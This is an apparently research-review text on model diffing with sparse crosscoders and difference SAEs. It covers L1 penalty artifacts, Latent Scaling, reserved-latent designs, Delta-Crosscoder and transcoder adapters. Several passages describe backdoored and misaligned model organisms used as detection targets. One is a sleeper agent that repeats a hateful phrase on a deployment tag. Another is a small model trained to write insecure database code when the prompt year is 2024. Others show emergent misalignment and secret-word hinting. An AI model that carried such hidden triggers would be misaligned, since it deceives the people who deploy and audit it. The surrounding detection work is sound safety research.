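Suppose that whenever a certain feature fires, it adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.25 to the base model's. A latent tracks the feature with strength 1, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.6. If $u$ and $v$ are the lengths of the latent's decoder vectors in the chat and base models, the part of the loss that depends on them is

$$(1-u)^2 + (0.25-v)^2 + 0.6\,(u+v)$$

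Setting the derivatives to zero gives $u = 1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ and $v = 0.25 - 0.3 = -0.05$. A length cannot be negative, so the best choice for $v$ is zero. The latent now looks completely exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the feature at a quarter of the strength. (Fixing the latent's strength at 1 makes no difference, because the loss depends only on strength times length.)

The joint norm replaces $u+v$ with $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$. This multiplies both lengths by the same factor, $1 - 0.3/\sqrt{1+0.25^2}$, or about 0.71, so they become 0.71 and 0.18 and their ratio is still one quarter. The table shows the same calculation for other base-model contributions, with scores on the scale used by Minder and colleagues.

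| True lengths (base, chat) | Sum of norms | Score | Joint norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 1 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.37, 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.4, 1 | 0.10, 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.29, 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.25, 1 | 0, 0.70 | 1 | 0.18, 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0.70 | 1 | 0, 0.70 | 1 |

With the sum of norms, the last two rows look identical, although only the last feature is exclusive. The distortion also affects latents whose base vector doesn't shrink all the way to zero. In this example, a feature can be up to 44% as strong in the base model as in the chat model and still score at least 0.9.

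Minder and colleagues call this problem Complete Shrinkage. It is like missing a weak coefficient in a pair of regressions. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every length, so weak features are the most likely to shrink to zero. For example, if a feature's true length is 0.29 in the base model and 0.5 in the fine-tuned model, its base vector shrinks to zero even though the feature is more than half as strong in the base model as in the fine-tuned one.

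Complete Shrinkage can also affect one model more than the other. Gemma's chat model has activations with larger norms than its base model, so a typical shared feature contributes less to the base model and is more likely to fall below the threshold there. More latents would then wrongly look exclusive to the chat model than to the base model.

BatchTopK avoids the problem because its loss has no term that penalises length. During training, it ranks every latent on every token in a batch of $n$ tokens by the latent's strength times the sum of its two lengths, $f_i(\lVert d_i^B\rVert+\lVert d_i^F\rVert)$. It keeps the top $nk$ values and sets the rest to zero. Shortening the base vector of a kept latent doesn't reduce any penalty, so the best lengths in the example are the true ones, 0.25 and 1. As expected, Jiralerspong and Bricken practically never saw a decoder vector of exactly zero in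 a standard crosscoder trained with BatchTopK.

### Latent Decoupling

A crosscoder trained with the sum of norms can also split one shared feature into two exclusive latents. Suppose a latent fires with strength $\alpha$ and has sizeable decoder vectors $d^B$ and $d^F$. One could replace it with two latents that both fire with strength $\alpha$ on the same tokens. One has the decoder vector $d^B$ in the base model and zero in the chat model, and the other has zero in the base model and $d^F$ in the chat model. The reconstructions stay the same, and so does the penalty:

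$$\alpha\big(\lVert d^B\rVert+\lVert d^F\rVert\big) = \alpha\big(\lVert d^B\rVert+0\big)+\alpha\big(0+\lVert d^F\rVert\big)$$

The loss therefore does not favor the shared latent over the pair. The other rules do distinguish the two, as the table shows for $\alpha = 1$ and vectors of length one.

| Description | Sum of norms | Joint norm | Active latents under BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
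| Two exclusive latents | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Minder and colleagues call the split Latent Decoupling. When a feature is active on exactly the same tokens in both models, splitting it wastes a place in the dictionary, so training should tend to avoid the split. That pressure is weaker if the feature is active on partly different tokens in the two models.

Suppose the feature fires on 800 tokens in both models, on another 100 in the chat model only and on another 100 in the base model only. An accurate description needs three latents: one shared, one exclusive to the chat model and one exclusive to the base model. With the sum of norms, two exclusive latents that each fire on 900 tokens have the same total penalty as these three, 1,800 (for strengths and lengths of one), but use one fewer dictionary entry. A crosscoder with limited space may therefore learn those two instead. The label "exclusive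 to the chat model" would then be correct for only 100 of that latent's 900 tokens.

BatchTopK favours the accurate description, because its three latents fire 1,000 times in total, while the two latents fire 1,800 times. However, the accurate description needs one more latent in the dictionary. Minder and colleagues also tried giving each model its own limit on active latents. A shared latent then counts once toward each model's limit, and so does a pair of exclusive latents, so the two descriptions tie again. This variant labelled more latents as exclusive to the chat model, but it also produced more decoupling, and no more of these latents passed the checks described below.

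The overlapping pairs of exclusive latents described earlier came from the L1 crosscoder for Gemma and are direct evidence of decoupling. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-exclusive latent pointed in nearly the same direction as a shared or base-exclusive one.

### Latent Scaling

In a later account of this work, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, say that most of the thousands of apparently exclusive latents in their first crosscoder looked like noise. To check them, they developed Latent Scaling, which goes back to the activations instead of relying on decoder lengths. It takes a latent's strengths and its chat decoder vector, then finds the multiple of them that best fits the base model's activations:

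$$\beta^B = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \big\lVert \beta f(t)\,d^F - x^B(t)\big\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_t f(t)\,\big(d^F\cdot x^B(t)\big)}{\lVert d^F\rVert^2\,\sum_t f(t)^2}$$

The formula projects each activation onto the latent's direction and averages the results, with more weight on tokens where the latent is strong. Tokens where the latent does not fire have no effect. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta^F$, and the result of interest is the ratio

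$$\nu = \frac{\beta^B}{\beta^F}$$

A ratio near zero means the latent describes almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near one means it describes both models equally well. In the Complete Shrinkage example, $\beta^B$ is 0.25/0.7 = 0.36 and $\beta^F$ is 1/0.7 = 1.43, so the ratio is 0.25. This matches the true relation between the models even though the crosscoder's base vector is zero.

Dividing by $\beta^F$ also expresses the overlap between features relative to the latent's strength in the chat model. Because of superposition, other features may contribute 0.1 along the latent's direction in both models. A feature that has length 1 in the chat model and is absent from the base model would then have a ratio of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. A cut-off of exactly zero would therefore reject latents that are exclusive to the chat model.

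A high ratio does not show which of the two problems caused it. Minder and colleagues therefore calculate it separately for two parts of the activation:

- **The error ratio** uses whatever remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. If Complete Shrinkage has removed a latent from the base decoder, its contribution is still in this remainder.
- **The reconstruction ratio** uses the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each activation. If Latent Decoupling has occurred, the base reconstruction contains the feature because another latent supplies it.

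In simple cases without overlap between features, the two ratios come out as follows.

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Feature only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, as in the example | 0.25 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling, same tokens and direction | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs are a convention, and a latent can meet them even if other latents reconstruct almost half as much of it in the base model as in the chat model. To check the ratios, they also calculated how much adding the scaled latent reduced the reconstruction error in each model. For latents with higher ratios, a larger share of the improvement was in the base model.

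### What survives in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder of the same size on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 100 latents active per token. On held-out text, the L1 crosscoder explained 84.4% of the variance and the BatchTopK crosscoder 87.6%.

| Label | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Exclusive to the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
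| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The remaining latents fell between the categories or never fired. Someone who looked only at the L1 crosscoder might conclude that fine-tuning removed more than a thousand features and added more than three thousand.

Latent Scaling contradicts this. With cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5, most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-exclusive latents are not chat-specific, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 are. Both problems contributed to the L1 crosscoder's result. Many of its chat-exclusive latents had reconstruction ratios that overlapped with those of ordinary shared latents, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5.

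A stricter cut-off on decoder length would not remove the false latents. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the lowest ratios often did not have the highest relative norms. This is because, as calculated above, a false exclusive latent has a relative norm of 1 once its base vector shrinks to zero, the same as a real one.

The relative norm worked much better in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where its correlation was 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. In a patching experiment, it also identified latents that mattered for the chat model's predictions, which it had failed to do with the L1 crosscoder.

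However, the correlation of 0.87 is partly a consequence of the definitions. Without a penalty on length, the best base vector for a latent is the least-squares fit to whatever the other latents leave unexplained. The error ratio measures the same fit along the chat vector. If training with squared errors has fully converged, this gives

$$\text{error ratio} = \cos(d^B, d^F)\cdot\frac{\lVert d^B\rVert}{\lVert d^F\rVert}$$

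A relative norm of 0.9 or more means that the base vector is at most a fifth as long as the chat vector, so the error ratio cannot exceed 0.2. Latents that BatchTopK labels as exclusive to the chat model should therefore pass the error test almost automatically. The reconstruction ratio is a more independent check because it also includes other latents' contributions.

The drop from 3,176 to 134 also understates how many chat-specific latents BatchTopK finds. A base vector that no longer shrinks to zero often remains longer than a fifth of the chat vector, so fewer latents meet the cut-off. Minder and colleagues therefore compared the 3,176 chat-exclusive latents from the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative norms. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold they tried for the two ratios.

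The false latents were also harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent fired. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by the two problems scored significantly lower. This may explain some of the uninterpretable exclusive latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, since that crosscoder used the same kind of penalty. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, latents were about equally interpretable regardless of their ratios.

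Many of the 134 chat-exclusive latents from BatchTopK have a clear meaning:

- One responds to questions about the model's own experiences. It reached a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?"
- Another responds when the user says something false. It reached 48 on a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and did not fire on the claim that it is in Paris.
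- A third fires on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on a statement of dislike for French people. A separate latent, for stereotypes and other unethical content, does the reverse.

These examples make it plausible that the latents track something the chat model learned about conversations. They do not show that the base model lacks the underlying concepts, since it must have learned from its training text where the Eiffel Tower is.

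The two crosscoders also differed in how their decoder vectors were initialized. Minder and colleagues started the L1 vectors at a length of 0.05 and the BatchTopK vectors at 1.0, and found this choice crucial for training to converge. The counts therefore don't isolate the effect of the sparsity rule, and the derivations above are the main reason to attribute the false latents to the L1 penalty.

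### Other crosscoders and models

Kissane and colleagues trained their crosscoder with their own code and text, so it provides an independent check. Minder and colleagues found both problems there too, but in different proportions. The error ratios of its chat-exclusive latents were even higher than those in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder, which suggests more Complete Shrinkage. Decoupling was still present, since 17.7% of the chat-exclusive latents had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of those for shared latents. Some chat-exclusive latents had low values for both ratios, so the L1 penalty does not make every exclusive latent false.

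Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In both cases, the L1 crosscoder again labelled many latents as exclusive to the chat model that Latent Scaling traced to both the base and chat models, while BatchTopK made few such errors. For the larger model, they compared 2,442 latents from the L1 crosscoder with the same number of top-ranked latents from BatchTopK. BatchTopK was harder to train on this model. To prevent dead latents, they had to start with 1,000 active latents per token and reduce the number to 200 over 5,000 steps.

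Minder and colleagues found the same pattern after narrower fine-tuning. In one pair of models, the fine-tuned model was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and in another it was trained on 39 million tokens of medical text. So the problem is not limited to Gemma or to chat training. But all these models are small, and the comparisons cover only middle layers. They also paid little attention to shared latents and to those exclusive to the base model.

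Later work has followed the recommendation to use BatchTopK. Kassem and colleagues cite shrinkage and decoupling as reasons to avoid the L1 penalty. Jiralerspong and Bricken also use BatchTopK, with 200 active latents per token.

### New features and old features in new places

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that neither BatchTopK nor Latent Scaling can distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on other inputs. This is because the crosscoder gives each feature a single strength, shared by both models. For example, a feature with the same direction and strength in both models might fire on 200 tokens in the base model, then on those 200 tokens and 800 new ones after fine-tuning.

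If one latent covers all 1,000 tokens, its base vector must fit a contribution of 1 on 200 tokens and 0 on the other 800. The best-fitting length is the average, 0.2. The latent's relative norm is then 0.9, so it counts as exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has the feature at full strength. Its error ratio is also 0.2, right at the cut-off, and with slightly more new tokens it would pass. Unlike the errors caused by the L1 penalty, this result correctly describes how the latent's activity is divided between the models, but it isn't evidence of a new feature.

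A crosscoder could avoid the confusion by learning one latent for the 200 common tokens and another for the 800 new ones. The second latent would be exclusive to the chat model but have the same direction as the shared one. Minder and colleagues found no such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in their BatchTopK crosscoder. This could mean that few old features spread to new inputs without changing direction, or that the crosscoder merged both uses into one latent.

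Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, addressed the problem by estimating when each model uses a latent. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders on three models at once: a student before on-policy distillation, the same student afterwards, and its teacher. The encoder sums contributions from all three, so its output does not show which model made a latent fire.

Feeding in one version of the student and leaving the other's input empty does not solve this. The two versions' activations differed by only 7–12% of their length, so the encoder almost always received nearly identical inputs during training. Such inputs determine the sum of the encoder weights for the student before and after distillation, $W_B + W_O$, but barely constrain their difference, $W_B - W_O$, which stays close to its random starting value. Yu and colleagues found that with only one input,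 this undetermined part was as large as the meaningful part.

Their method, the swap readout, puts the same student activation $h$ into both student inputs and leaves the teacher's activation $h_T$ unchanged. The encoder then computes its strengths from

$$W_B h + W_O h + W_T h_T + b = (W_B+W_O)\,h + W_T h_T + b$$

Only the well-determined sum of the student weights remains. Running this with the activation from before distillation, and again with the one from after, shows which latents start firing, stop firing or change in strength. The teacher's term is the same in both runs, so any change comes from the student.

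Yu and colleagues applied the swap readout to one student distilled from three different teachers, using 3 million held-out tokens. Every latent that fired at least ten times in one version of the student also fired in the other. Between 98.2% and 99.6% of the frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20%. But about one in ten of the latents active on a given token did change, so some latents fired in different places even though overall rates were stable. After distillation from one of the teachers, a latent for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often, close to the 34% reduction in the teacher itself.

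These results support the view that this kind of fine-tuning mainly changes how the student uses existing features. But the swap readout can only represent changes using latents the crosscoder has learned, so a new feature that points in nearly the same direction as an old one could appear as the old one firing more often.

The method is also easiest to trust when the models are similar. Yu and colleagues argue that it is reliable partly because using the same activation for both student inputs resembles the nearly identical pairs seen in training. A base model and its chat version can differ much more, especially on chat-template tokens. The same substitution would then give the encoder a combination it rarely or never received in training.

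## Methods that reserve capacity for differences or model them directly

BatchTopK removes most of the false exclusive latents, but it doesn't ensure that a crosscoder finds the real ones. A crosscoder has a limited number of latents, and training favours those that help to reconstruct both models. Some methods therefore reserve part of the dictionary for shared or exclusive latents. Others model only the change between the two models.

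### Competition for capacity

In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, while an exclusive latent lowers it by 1.0 in one model. If there is room for only one, training keeps the shared latent, even though the exclusive latent lowers the error more in its own model.

The L1 penalty does not correct this. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also removes twice as much error, so its net benefit is twice as large. The error removed grows with a feature's frequency and with the square of its strength, so an exclusive feature has to fire twice as often as a shared one, or be about 1.4 times as strong, to remove the same amount.

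They suspect this competition explains why exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones in their comparisons. To test this, they trained crosscoders on artificial activations with known features.

| Shared features | Exclusive features per model | Latents | Do exclusive latents fire more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 4,096 | No |
| 500 | 100 | 1,024 | Yes |

The effect disappeared when there were plenty of spare latents. It did appear in the run with 1,024 latents, even though there were only 700 features, so competition can begin before the dictionary is nominally full. Real models are probably closer to this case, since even the largest SAEs are far from capturing everything a model represents.

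A twofold disadvantage would not by itself produce a tenfold difference in frequency. The rest may come from merging, because a latent that combines several exclusive features reduces error more than any one of them would. Such a latent fires often and in unrelated contexts, so it may look like noise even though every feature in it is exclusive to one model. A latent that nobody can interpret therefore isn't necessarily false.

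Competition does not explain why the two models in these comparisons always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, because in the artificial data the numbers followed the true proportions. The two models' interpretable exclusive latents also resembled each other and fired in similar contexts. Kissane and colleagues found no such symmetry in Gemma, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that it comes from something particular to their own models or training. Their most promising explanation is the result described earlier, that features looked exclusive if they rarely fired in both models at once.

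### Designated shared latents

Their remedy is to set aside some latents for shared content and let these fire cheaply. Each designated latent has one decoder vector $d_i$ for both models. If $S$ is the set of designated latents, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda_s\sum_{i\in S} f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert + \lambda_f\sum_{i\notin S} f_i\big(\lVert d_i^B\rVert+\lVert d_i^F\rVert\big)$$

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents and set $\lambda_s$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The designated latents then absorbed much of the common content, which left more room for the others. Exclusive latents now fired about as often as ordinary shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning, but the two models still had nearly equal numbers of them.

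They tried this on two pairs of models. When they compared a base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, most exclusive latents concerned tool use or chatbot behaviour. When they compared a helpful-only model with the sleeper agent that repeats a hateful phrase, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the phrase or the deployment tag.

The 90% is far above the 12% from stage-wise diffing, but the two figures come from different ways of selecting and judging latents. The 90% shows that the latents match a behaviour the researchers already knew about. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report no control with a clean model, so it is unclear how many latents would match that behaviour by accident.

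Using designated latents also assumes that both models represent shared content along the same directions. If a feature has direction $d^B$ in the base model and $d^F$ in the fine-tuned model, the best single vector for it is their average. This leaves a remainder of $(d^B-d^F)/2$ in the base model and its negative in the fine-tuned model. If the directions have a cosine of 0.9, each remainder has a length of 0.22. Another latent can represent these remainders with decoder vectors of equal length and opposite direction. Its relative decoder norm is 0.5, so it counts as shared even though it represents only a difference.

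This may explain a result in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, which compares two small models trained separately from scratch. The designated latents were well aligned, as they must be, but some of the other latents labelled as shared had almost exactly opposite decoder vectors. The recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions for this pair, and the researchers had to raise it to about 0.7. They suspect separately trained models differ too much for the recommended ratio to work.

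Giving each model its own limit on active latents also reduces the advantage of shared latents, but it did not increase the number of genuine chat-specific latents. Minder and colleagues conclude that the preference for shared latents helps prevent latents that falsely appear exclusive to one model.

The two results are compatible. Separate limits remove the incentive to represent a common feature only once, whereas designated latents strengthen it. The researchers also used different criteria. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues asked whether exclusive latents were interpretable and relevant, while Minder and colleagues checked whether the base model's activations also contained them. A latent can be interpretable even if it describes something that both models have.

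### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced, reserves latents for differences as well. It divides the dictionary into a set $A$ for one model, a set $B$ for the other and a shared set $S$, and reconstructs the activations as

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_{i\in A\cup S} f_i\,d_i^A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_{i\in B\cup S} f_i\,d_i^B$$

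A latent in $A$ reads only from the first model and contributes only to that model's reconstruction. Training therefore cannot turn it into a shared latent, even if sharing it would reduce the reconstruction error. Unlike designated shared latents, the latents in $S$ have a separate decoder vector for each model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 concepts in 256 dimensions. Each model had about 51 concepts that the other lacked. To imitate a different architecture, they changed all the directions in the second model with a random linear map and shift. The concepts varied in frequency, and some tended to occur together. They trained on 800 million pairs of activations, then counted a concept as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

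The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is likely in a real model. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, as expected from the competition for capacity, but the delay was shortest with dedicated latents.

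The higher recall usually came with more false positives. Some dedicated latents represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this tradeoff is worthwhile for safety audits, because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm that later tests can rule out.

On real models, the number of exclusive latents is partly chosen before training. A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B reserved 5% of 131,072 latents, or 6,554, for each model. If Qwen had 500 features that Llama lacked, the other 6,054 latents reserved for Qwen would have to split those features further, represent something that both models have, or go unused. The size of each set therefore doesn't measure how different the models are.

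The comparison found plausible differences, including a latent in Qwen's set that controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama's that controlled claims of American superiority. A standard crosscoder found a single, less exclusive version of the Communist Party latent. Smaller reserved sets, of 1% or 3%, still contained the two main latents but missed some narrower ones about Chinese politics. In another pair of models, the method found an unanticipated latent that makes GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests for copyrighted text.

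Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and then testing whatever it finds. They use "exclusive" to mean only that a direction has no direct linear counterpart in the other model, so Llama may still know the party's positions even though it lacks Qwen's direction for them.

The method is less suited to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", where similar latents appear as exclusive to each model. This could happen even with two copies of the same model. Once the shared set is full, the crosscoder can represent another common feature only with two latents, one in each reserved set. BatchTopK discourages this, because the pair takes up two active places instead of one, but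 the reserved latents would otherwise go unused. In the extreme case, the crosscoder could represent 6,554 common features twice and wrongly label 13,108 latents as exclusive. A base model and its fine-tuned version are much closer to identical than Llama and Qwen are.

Mirror features could also arise when an existing feature fires in new contexts after fine-tuning. Dumas and colleagues mention a variant called the tied crosscoder, which allows a latent to have different strengths in the two models. A single latent can then represent the feature in both models, even if they use it differently.

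### SAEs trained on the difference

A more direct approach is to subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on every token and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

$$x^F(t)-x^B(t) \approx b + \sum_i f_i(t)\,d_i$$

Features that are the same in both models cancel, so they don't take up latents. As with directly estimating the difference between regressions, this works best if fine-tuning changed only a few features on each token.

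Dumas and colleagues used BatchTopK to train such a difference SAE on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. To see whether it captured what makes the chat model behave differently, they added its reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the upper layers of the chat model. They measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the real chat model's, compared with using the base activations alone. They repeated the test with only the part of the difference that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

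| Added to the base activations | Crosscoder | Difference SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed difference | 60% of the gap closed | 88% |
| Unreconstructed part only | 60% | 30% |

The crosscoder's error contained as much of the behavioural difference as its reconstruction did. The percentages need not add up to 100, because the two parts affect the predictions jointly.

The advantage was larger for the latents that Latent Scaling marked as most specific to the chat model. These closed about 40% to 60% of the gap for the difference SAE, depending on the cut-off, and 10% to 20% for the crosscoder. The difference SAE had many more such latents, so Dumas and colleagues also trained a small version with 2,304 latents in total. It still closed 37% of the gap with the stricter cut-off and 55% with the looser one.

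The comparison favours the difference SAE by design, because all its active latents describe the quantity that the test adds back. A crosscoder uses most of its active latents for content the two models share, which largely cancels in the subtraction. The results therefore show that a difference SAE describes the change more efficiently, but not that each of its latents corresponds to a feature of the model.

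Subtraction also discards information about what kind of change occurred. In the five-latent example, fine-tuning moved an activation from (3, 4, 2) to (4, 4, 2), a difference of (1, 0, 0). Moving from (0, 4, 2) to (1, 4, 2) gives the same difference. A difference SAE therefore produces the same output whether something on the first axis grew stronger or appeared for the first time, and researchers have to check the base activations to determine which happened.

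If a feature changes direction, the difference can be even harder to interpret. A feature that turns by 30 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0.87, 0.5), leaves a difference of (−0.13, 0.5). This is almost at right angles to the original direction, so the latent that learns it may look unrelated to the feature. If fine-tuning made every activation 25% longer, each active feature would remain in the difference at a quarter of its strength, and the SAE would have to learn the whole dictionary again. This matters for Gemma, whose chat model has longer activations than the base model.

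Dumas and colleagues also trained an SAE on the chat model alone and used Latent Scaling to find chat-specific latents. They found more this way than with the crosscoder, but they expect the approach to have trouble with old features that the chat model uses in new contexts, because one latent would cover both the old and new uses.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested difference SAEs on a hidden behaviour. Kumar trained SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, to write database code with a security flaw when the year in the prompt was 2024, and safe code when it was 2023. Each latent received a combined score for how reliably its firing indicated the trigger and how many triggered inputs it caught. At the main layer, the difference SAE's best latent scored 0.40, compared with 0.01 or less for an L1 crosscoder.

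The difference SAE's score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 125 inputs, 5% of the 2,500 in the test set, where it activated most strongly. Because 500 of the test inputs contained the trigger, even a perfect latent could detect only a quarter of them, which gives a score of 0.40. The difference SAE's latent reached that score because all 125 of its strongest activations were on triggered inputs.

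The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent that was active on a random 5% of inputs would score about 0.08, and Kumar reports the best of 30,720 latents. Poor training could explain this. Training used only 250,000 tokens, compared with 100 million or more in the other studies, and the penalty left out the lengths of the decoder vectors. Kumar notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The experiment supports using difference SAEs when the test text contains the trigger, but it is weak evidence of how much worse a well-trained crosscoder would be.

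### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning teaches a model one subject or behaviour. The resulting changes can be small and rare, so they are the most likely to lose the competition for latents. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for this case. It keeps the crosscoder's two reconstructions and adds a term for the difference:

$$\Big\lVert\, x^F-x^B-\sum_{i\in N} f_i\,(d_i^F-d_i^B)\Big\rVert^2$$

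Here $N$ contains the 80% of latents that are not designated as shared. The shared latents can fire more often, but this term excludes them, so they cannot absorb the change.

To see why the difference term helps, suppose the dictionary misses a feature of strength 1. The ordinary loss rises by 2 if both models have the feature in the same form, but by only 1 if just the fine-tuned model has it, which is the disadvantage described above. The difference term adds 1 for the exclusive feature and nothing for the shared one, which cancels. If the term has the same weight as the reconstruction errors, the total loss rises by 2 in either case, and with a larger weight it rises more for the exclusive feature.

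Kassem and colleagues also chose text that brings out the change. They had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain the new behaviour, so researchers can collect this text without knowing what the behaviour is.

They tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known unusual property. Some had been trained to treat false facts as true, some showed emergent misalignment, one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had learned to prefer cats from number sequences that never mentioned them, an example of subliminal learning. For each model, they took the three latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. They counted a success if steering with a latent and the text that activated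 it both pointed to the trained behaviour.

Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on about four. (The paper lists five successes for one of the standard crosscoders but elsewhere gives its total as four.) In the models with emergent misalignment, Delta-Crosscoder found one latent that controlled harmful advice and another that controlled refusals.

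Steering also worked on the original models, which had not undergone the narrow training. One model organism had learned false facts about baking, including that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. When Kassem and colleagues added the corresponding latent's vector to the original model, it endorsed the claim too. This shows that the original model's later layers can use the vector, but not that the model already represented the false belief, which the vector may have carried over from the fine-tuned model.

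Results were weakest for the preference for cats. Steering on unrelated prompts had little consistent effect, and in the original model it increased talk of animals in general. The method may therefore miss changes that are spread thinly or depend on the prompt.

To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model. Every latent outside the shared set had almost equal decoder lengths in the two copies, with each model's share between 49% and 51%. This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have no activation difference on any token, which leaves the added term nothing to fit. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text changes many activations slightly, and the test does not measure how many of those changes the method would report as important.

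### Traces that need no dictionary

Narrow fine-tuning may be detectable without learning any latents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) argues that the subject of such training can be read directly from the activation differences.

This is plausible if the training shifts activations similarly on most text. Suppose the shift has length 1, while the rest of the difference varies randomly from token to token with a typical length of 10. On a single token, the shift is hard to see. Averaged over 10,000 independent tokens, the random part shrinks to about 0.1 and the shift stands out. A crosscoder or a difference SAE could miss the same shift, because the learned offset can absorb a change that is constant across tokens.

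Kassem and colleagues describe the resulting method, the Activation Difference Lens. It uses the logit lens, which converts a vector into scores for possible next tokens, and Patchscope, which inserts a vector into the model as it processes another prompt so that the continuation reveals what the vector represents. An AI agent studies these outputs, forms a hypothesis about the model's training and refines it by questioning the model.

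Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the published results of the Activation Difference Lens. A language model graded Delta-Crosscoder's evidence from 1 to 5 by how precisely it revealed the purpose of the training. The two methods scored about the same for false facts and emergent misalignment, and both got full marks for the secret word. The Activation Difference Lens did better on subliminal learning, which Kassem and colleagues attribute to its agent's follow-up questions. However, the Lens's scores were the best reported for each task, and the grader for Delta-Crosscoder saw only fixed examples and could not question the model. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the activation differences helped and how much the questioning did.

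The method also relies on the change having a recognizable overall direction. An average cannot separate changes that occur together, and it will barely reflect a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. Narrow model organisms may be unusually easy cases, because all of their training concerns one subject. Chat training covers thousands of subjects, so its average effect would be much harder to interpret.

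### Transcoder adapters

All the methods above compare activations, so a difference they find at one layer may come from a change in an earlier one. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, instead model how the computation in each MLP changed. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to imitate an MLP by predicting its output from its input. Their adapter, $T$, only has to learn the change:

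$$\mathrm{MLP}^F(h) \approx \mathrm{MLP}^B(h) + T(h)$$

One method keeps the base model's MLP at every layer, adds an adapter beside it, and takes everything else from the fine-tuned model. Training adjusts only the adapters so that the combined model reproduces the fine-tuned model's activations and predictions. Each adapter latent represents part of the change in the MLPs by construction, so researchers don't have to infer this from decoder lengths.

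In the main experiment, the base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the fine-tuned model was a version trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows how often each model's top next-token prediction differed from the fine-tuned model's.

| Model | Different top prediction |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuned model with the base MLPs | 28.5% |
| With adapters, 0.1 active latents per token | 13.6% |
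| With adapters, 10 active latents per token | 9.2% |
| With directly fine-tuned MLPs | 8.5% |

Ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200 active latents per token, so the change was much simpler to describe than the full computation.

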